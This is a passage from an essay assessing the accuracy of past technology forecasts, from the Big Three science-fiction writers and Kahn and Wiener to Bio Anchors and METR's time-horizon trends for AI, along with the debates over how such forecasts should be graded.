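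Arb's file on Clarke has similar cases. It counts as right his remark that we should start worrying about "a higher level of values" for AI, though this is advice and the scorer called it "almost too vague to mean anything". In the same 1986 book, Clarke predicted that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would increasingly work as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear plant inspectors, cybernetic companions and astronauts. Arb entered the jobs separately and scored the first four as right and companions as wrong. For crime fighters, it cited robot police dogs and a police robot that killed a suspect in Dallas with a bomb. Under Luu's rule about "and", the whole sentence would be one wrong prediction instead of four right and one wrong.

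But Arb was sometimes harsher than Luu would have been. Clarke suggested that we "may one day" have machines resembling 3D printers, which Arb marked right, and that the time "may come" when nearly all freight goes by air, which Arb marked wrong. Luu would have scored neither. Clarke also wrote that the time "will certainly come" when surgeons can operate on patients a world away. Arb marked this wrong because remote surgery is still rare, although Clarke set no deadline. The flying cars come from a passing comparison with teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers", which is not really a forecast.

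Arb also counted as a miss the book's warning that computers able to write programs would force thousands of programmers to retrain. This had not happened by 2019. AI now writes a large share of new software, so the warning looks better than it did when Arb scored it.

The bounty corrected some errors. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a continent-wide radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb scored this as right, apparently because autopilots exist. After a reader of Karnofsky's post objected, Arb's data collector changed the score to ambiguous and paid him, though the reader still thought the prediction was simply wrong. The reader also defended Heinlein's prediction that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, which Arb had marked wrong. He then checked his own copy and found that the passage was about hospitals on the Moon for old people,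 which supported Arb's reading that Heinlein meant travel for the masses.

Context can also count in the writer's favour. Leech recalls that he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under a different name. Checking for other names catches successes that a grader would otherwise miss, but a grader who looks hard enough can find a match for almost any vague claim.

Neither Arb nor Karnofsky appears to have published a reply to Luu, though Luu thanks Leech and Yagudin for comments on his essay. Arb had already conceded part of his point. In its report, which Luu quotes, Arb calls the predictions "usually very vague" and notes that almost none specify what a technology will achieve by a given year. In the discussion with readers, the data collector agreed that most were very far from modern forecasting questions, which are meant to have clear answers. Karnofsky, by contrast,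 calls the predictions "pretty detailed". He mentions the missing dates and finds many of Clarke's predictions hard to score, but he doesn't warn readers against comparing the hit rates with those for precise forecasts.

Luu accepts that the Big Three score significantly higher than his own futurists, even with near misses counted as wrong. Their lead would probably survive much stricter grading. If Luu threw out half of each writer's hits and counted the whole third group as wrong, Clarke would score 25%, Asimov 21% and Heinlein 17%. If he counted those hits as wrong instead of throwing them out, the scores would be 20%, 17% and 14%. The best of Luu's futurists scored 10%.

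Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025) tested whether language models could do this kind of grading more cheaply. Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, asked OpenAI's models to extract and score the predictions about technology in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same text. The reasoning model o1 was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model found 15 predictions to Arb's 14. Ten matched, and seven of those had the same score. Where the scores differed, the model's were generally harsher.

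The seven matches don't confirm Arb's scores, because Spicer treated agreement with Arb as the goal and had adjusted the instructions to bring the model closer to those scores. The test does suggest that someone could now grade many more writers with much less than the eight weeks of work Arb needed. It doesn't settle whose rules the model should follow, and Spicer cites Luu as someone who disputes that scores of this kind are informative.

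### How good do the forecasts need to be?

Karnofsky admits that he has no numerical benchmark for "fine". He says others could easily interpret the results differently, so he gives examples and links to the full sets of predictions. He also doesn't require high hit rates, because he thinks forecasts of transformative AI are worth taking seriously if they might be as good as Asimov's on hard questions or might be as bad as Heinlein's.

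Luu's recount makes little difference to this argument. Using Karnofsky's hit rates for difficult predictions, a reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely would give such a forecast a 27% chance of being right. Counting the third group as wrong lowers this to 21%. A 21% chance that AI will transform the world is still worth preparing for if a 27% chance is.

The kind of prediction involved is a bigger problem for the argument. A commenter on Karnofsky's post observed that AI that does science far better than people, or human minds running on computers, would be a much bigger change than the examples he gives. The Big Three's records support this objection. Many of Clarke's correct predictions, as Karnofsky noticed, amount to saying that progress won't be too exciting, and some of Heinlein's rule out things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. The misses Karnofsky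 quotes include fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea and robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. A hit rate that combines cautious and dramatic predictions will overstate the accuracy of the dramatic ones, and transformative AI is among the most dramatic predictions.

Karnofsky thinks the comparison is unfair in the other direction. He believes the Big Three were mostly guessing off the cuff, whereas his colleagues at Open Philanthropy spent thousands of hours on their reports about AI, weighed arguments on both sides and gave probabilities. Luu doubts that this effort makes the forecasts accurate. John Wentworth guessed in a comment that the reports' forecasts would turn out somewhat worse than the Big Three's, because people who write serious reports try to look respectable as well as to be right. He suggested comparing them with forecasts by consultancies and think tanks.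 Arb's data collector replied that the Big Three were biased too, towards being entertaining.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions

The best-known think-tank forecast of that period is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, the US Air Force's research arm, before co-founding the Hudson Institute, whose work the book draws on. Luu doesn't grade the book and only lists Karnofsky's comments on it among other people's evaluations. Karnofsky relies on an assessment by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser.

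Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, discusses the 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener's book listed as very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, the researcher Albright asked eight experts to rate each one as "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?", scored from 1 to 5. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defence.

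Karnofsky takes this 45% as another example of the 40 to 50% hit rates he often sees for interesting predictions. But Albright counted every prediction, and an innovation that everyone rated "Not Yet" counted as a miss, so the comparable figures for the Big Three are the lower ones (35%, 40% and 28%). Kahn and Wiener did better than all three, which is some evidence against Wentworth's guess, but not strong evidence, because nobody knows whether their list was equally hard. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled experts in 1967 to find out which innovations people already expected. Some items were also vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the panel disagreed most about those. Karnofsky mentions two other studies, having read only their abstracts, that found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. He finds those rates hard to interpret too, without knowing how hard the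 predictions were.

Kahn and Wiener look much worse when judged on their confidence. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it had "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, or they may have meant only that 90 to 95 of them each had a good chance of arriving, perhaps 65 to 90%.

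He prefers the first reading because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that everything on the first list must therefore have been above 83%. This is a little too strict, since one list can be likelier than another overall even if some items overlap. But Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading. Even at 65% each, about 65 of the innovations should have arrived, and about 45 did. Muehlhauser concludes that they were "hugely overconfident".

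Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but he thinks this is a separate failing from being unable to make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Like a high hit rate on easy predictions, good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If Kahn and Wiener had given each innovation a 45% chance, their calibration over the whole list would have been excellent with no more hits, but the forecasts wouldn't have shown readers that satellite television was more likely than human hibernation.

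The distinction supports Karnofsky's claim that old predictions are worth reading. It helps less in deciding how far to trust a stated probability of transformative AI, which depends on whether people who say 50% about distant events are right about half the time. Karnofsky chose not to have Arb record how confident the Big Three were. He suspects that stating uncertainty was less common in their day, and he lists calibration training among the reasons to take today's AI forecasters more seriously. But that training gives quick feedback on questions with known answers, and a forecast for 2060 can't be checked for decades.

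## Forecasting from growth curves, and the case of Bio Anchors

Calibration training does little to help a forecaster whose method is unsound. The method Luu distrusts most is extending an exponential trend, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage each period and so doubles at regular intervals.

The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many of Luu's futurists misread it to mean that everything good about computers would double every 18 months. Over 20 years, doubling every 24 months gives about 1,000-fold growth, while doubling every 18 months gives about 10,000-fold. So a forecaster who gets the growth rate slightly wrong can be off by a factor of ten even if growth never slows.

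A growth curve also doesn't show what produces the growth. For decades, smaller transistors had made computers faster. Around 2000, chip engineers expected those speed gains to diminish even if transistors kept shrinking, and Luu recalls that undergraduate courses covered the problem. Kurzweil was then predicting that computing would follow a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. This looked plausible because chip makers were briefly beating their industry's roadmap, but they were using methods that engineers didn't expect to keep working. Luu thinks a good forecast in 2000 would have put a lot of weight on much smaller gains and some on the technologies that might have kept up the old pace, though he doesn't claim that anyone could have known the outcome.

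A forecaster can get a curve right and still be wrong about its effects. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, and he inferred that by 2005 homes would have a huge number of them. He also expected people to adopt mobile phones and digital technology quickly, which would have given them less reason to want extra lines.

Finally, forecasters round their numbers up. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed a year per year, so that people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. Luu puts the actual gain at 0.2 years per year in the United States, 0.1 in its longer-lived groups and 0.3 worldwide. Most of the worldwide gain came from places with lower life expectancy catching up, which is a poor guide to how long people can live at best. Kurzweil likes to plot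 growth curves, but a plot of life expectancy since 1950 would have shown a roughly straight line that was starting to flatten. By 2016 he had moved his date for gaining more than a year per year to 2029.

These are good reasons to put wide margins around an extrapolation, but weaker reasons to expect less growth than the curve implies. Nearly all of Luu's examples are of people who expected too much, but an error in the growth rate compounds just as fast when a forecaster expects too little.

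### How Bio Anchors works

Luu argues that forecasts of advanced AI repeat the futurists' mistakes, and his main example is Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. The report forecasts transformative AI from estimates of the computing power needed to train it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called it the forecast he found most informative on the subject.

Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew, so she based her estimates on biology. Her lowest estimates came from the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and her highest from the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. The estimates in between were for a network about as powerful as a brain, which would need more training if it had to plan years ahead rather than a few seconds. She weighted these estimates,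 or "anchors", by how plausible she found them, which spread the probability over about 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

She then estimated how much computation a developer could afford in each future year, which depends on how much developers will spend, how many operations a dollar buys and how fast better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the probability that it requires no more computation than a developer could afford by then. Karnofsky summarizes the result as a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

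### The dispute over hardware prices

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that all this machinery mostly repackaged one assumption, that something like Moore's law would continue. He changed the forecast of how many operations a dollar would buy and watched what happened to the result for 2100:

| Improvement in operations per dollar | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
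| About 860-fold | 52% |
| About 86,000-fold | 66% |
| About 8.6 million-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 78% |
| Unlimited | 88% |

Luu adopts this criticism. He says Cotra, who is not an expert on chips, picked the crucial number "out of thin air", and he asks why she treats a 10,000-fold improvement as conservative. He would trust the result less than a plain guess of 80%, because someone who simply guesses is at least open about the uncertainty.

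His first version made the stronger charge that the model's results made no sense, because he mistakenly thought the 34% was already based on a 144-fold improvement in hardware. On that reading, a further sixfold improvement raised the chance by 18 points, while another 10,000-fold improvement raised it by only 26. The 34% is actually based on no improvement, so the 18 points come from an improvement of about 860-fold. A commenter on LessWrong traced the mistake to a misreading of nostalgebraist's post, and a reader called ESRogs told Luu, who corrected the essay.

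Read correctly, the table shows the forecast rising steadily, by six or seven percentage points for each tenfold improvement, until it reaches 78%. This is what one would expect from a model that spreads probability fairly evenly. Luu called his error "fairly major" but lucky, because he could have replaced it with another example and kept his conclusion. However, the corrected essay still calls the model "nonsense", even though the example had been his evidence that the model's results were nonsense.

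The same commenter, who disclosed that Cotra is his wife, defended the hardware forecast. He agreed that she isn't a chip expert, but argued that physics limits how far hardware can improve and that ordinary extrapolation gives a reasonable lower bound. Moving the chance from 34% to 78% requires a change of about seven orders of magnitude, which he considered a lot of uncertainty for one input. He added that the choice matters much less for the next 10 or 20 years, and that uncertainty about how much training AI needs is larger.

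He is right about the near term, but changing one input can lower the forecast for 2100 by 44 percentage points, so that forecast depends heavily on that input. Luu's intuitions would make it depend even more on hardware. He thinks 88% is too low for a world with unlimited free computing, and that 34% is too high for one in which computers stop improving, unless someone makes a strong case for it.

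A more general objection is that Cotra entered single numbers for several inputs she was unsure about. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the final distribution therefore leaves out her uncertainty about those inputs and should be much wider. Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defends the method as useful for setting rough limits on the date.

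### Which inputs proved wrong

By 2022, Cotra had brought her own median date forward to 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed her inputs using a comparison John Crox made in 2025. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, but most of Crox's findings also apply to Cotra's version.

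Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation, the input that Luu and nostalgebraist had attacked. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the gain was 3 times according to figures from Epoch AI. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective computing power (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

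Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need. That assumption made the forecast worse, although the study's own rate would also have been too low.

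Astral Codex Ten concludes that nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model could depend on one or two vague guesses. Nostalgebraist had mentioned the algorithm forecast in passing as another reason for doubt. A similar verdict seems fair for Luu, who correctly saw that a weakly supported growth rate could ruin the forecast, but picked the wrong rate and didn't suggest that the error would make the forecast too slow. The verdict on hardware is provisional because it assumes that transformative AI will arrive before chip improvements run out. If it doesn't, the hardware forecast could matter again.

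Researchers also disagree about how fast algorithms have improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, twice Epoch's rate in the review. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 32. Astral Codex Ten attributes AI's improvement since 2020 mainly to computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years, which would mean that Cotra neglected the most important input.

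### The length of tasks AI can complete

A newer growth curve has been tested more strictly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives them software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then fits a curve to each system's results to find its time horizon, the task length at which the system would succeed half the time. The time horizon measures how hard a task the system can do, and the system usually finishes much faster than a person.

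In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best systems could then do tasks of about an hour, so extending the curve would give seven or eight hours by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put the actual figure at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Growth remained exponential, but a forecast using the seven-month rate would have been about five times too low after 20 months.

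METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, already showed the faster rate. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so a forecaster had to choose where to start the curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, recognised the speed-up. It predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending much of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but growth had not slowed by November.

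Cotra, who now works at METR, faced the same choice. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, she calculated from the long-run trend that it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, and gave 40 hours as the upper end of her likely range. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. By March, she had raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours and no longer saw a solid trend that could rule out fully automated AI research soon (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

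She has also checked her less numerical forecasts. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) goes through ten tasks that she had given AI about an 80% or a 20% chance of managing by the end of the year. By August, mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, while video and practical organising were roughly on track, and nobody had yet seen an AI plan a whole wedding. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her forecasts for 2025, which she also reviewed on Planned Obsolescence, were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

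Luu's point about mechanisms helps explain the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that three of four measures accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and used more reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training has not targeted those conditions. A forecaster who understood the new training methods had a better chance of foreseeing where progress would speed up than one who had only the curve.

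The measurements are uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. The margin of error for the 12-hour result ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth was therefore easier than it looked, which makes the fast growth since then more impressive.

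The larger problem, which Dixon also had with phone lines, is working out what the curve implies for everything else. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), looks at work relevant to AI research, including tasks that require judgment. AI did much worse on those tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

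Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their AI completes. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and closer to what a new hire could do than to the daily work of someone who knows the project. So a forecaster could predict METR's curve correctly and still greatly overestimate what AI can do in an office.

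### Trend models against expert judgment

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested extrapolation beyond computers, using historical costs for 53 technologies. They extended each cost trend from various past dates, using only the data before each date, and measured the errors. In their model, costs fall at a steady average rate with random shocks that accumulate, so the margin of error widens the further ahead it forecasts. The measured errors matched the model's predictions. This partly answers Luu, because it shows that a forecaster can extend a curve and also estimate how wrong the result is likely to be. The test covered costs, however, not what people will do with cheaper technology.

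*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) checked trend models and experts' estimates for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The trend models did better overall. Their middle forecasts were closer to the real costs, and their ranges included those costs much more often. Nearly all the forecasts, including the models', still underestimated progress. Luu's contrast between people who understand a field and people who extend curves is therefore too simple, at least for costs, since experts can do worse than a curve with realistic error ranges.

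In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, the accurate generalists whom Tetlock studied, and it has since checked some of their predictions about AI. Three questions were about benchmark scores by mid-2025, and a fourth was about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. On average, the AI specialists had given the actual outcomes a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. For the Olympiad result, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Four questions are too few to rank the groups with confidence, but the specialists' lead fits Luu's view that knowledge of a field matters more than general forecasting skill. Like Cotra, both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.
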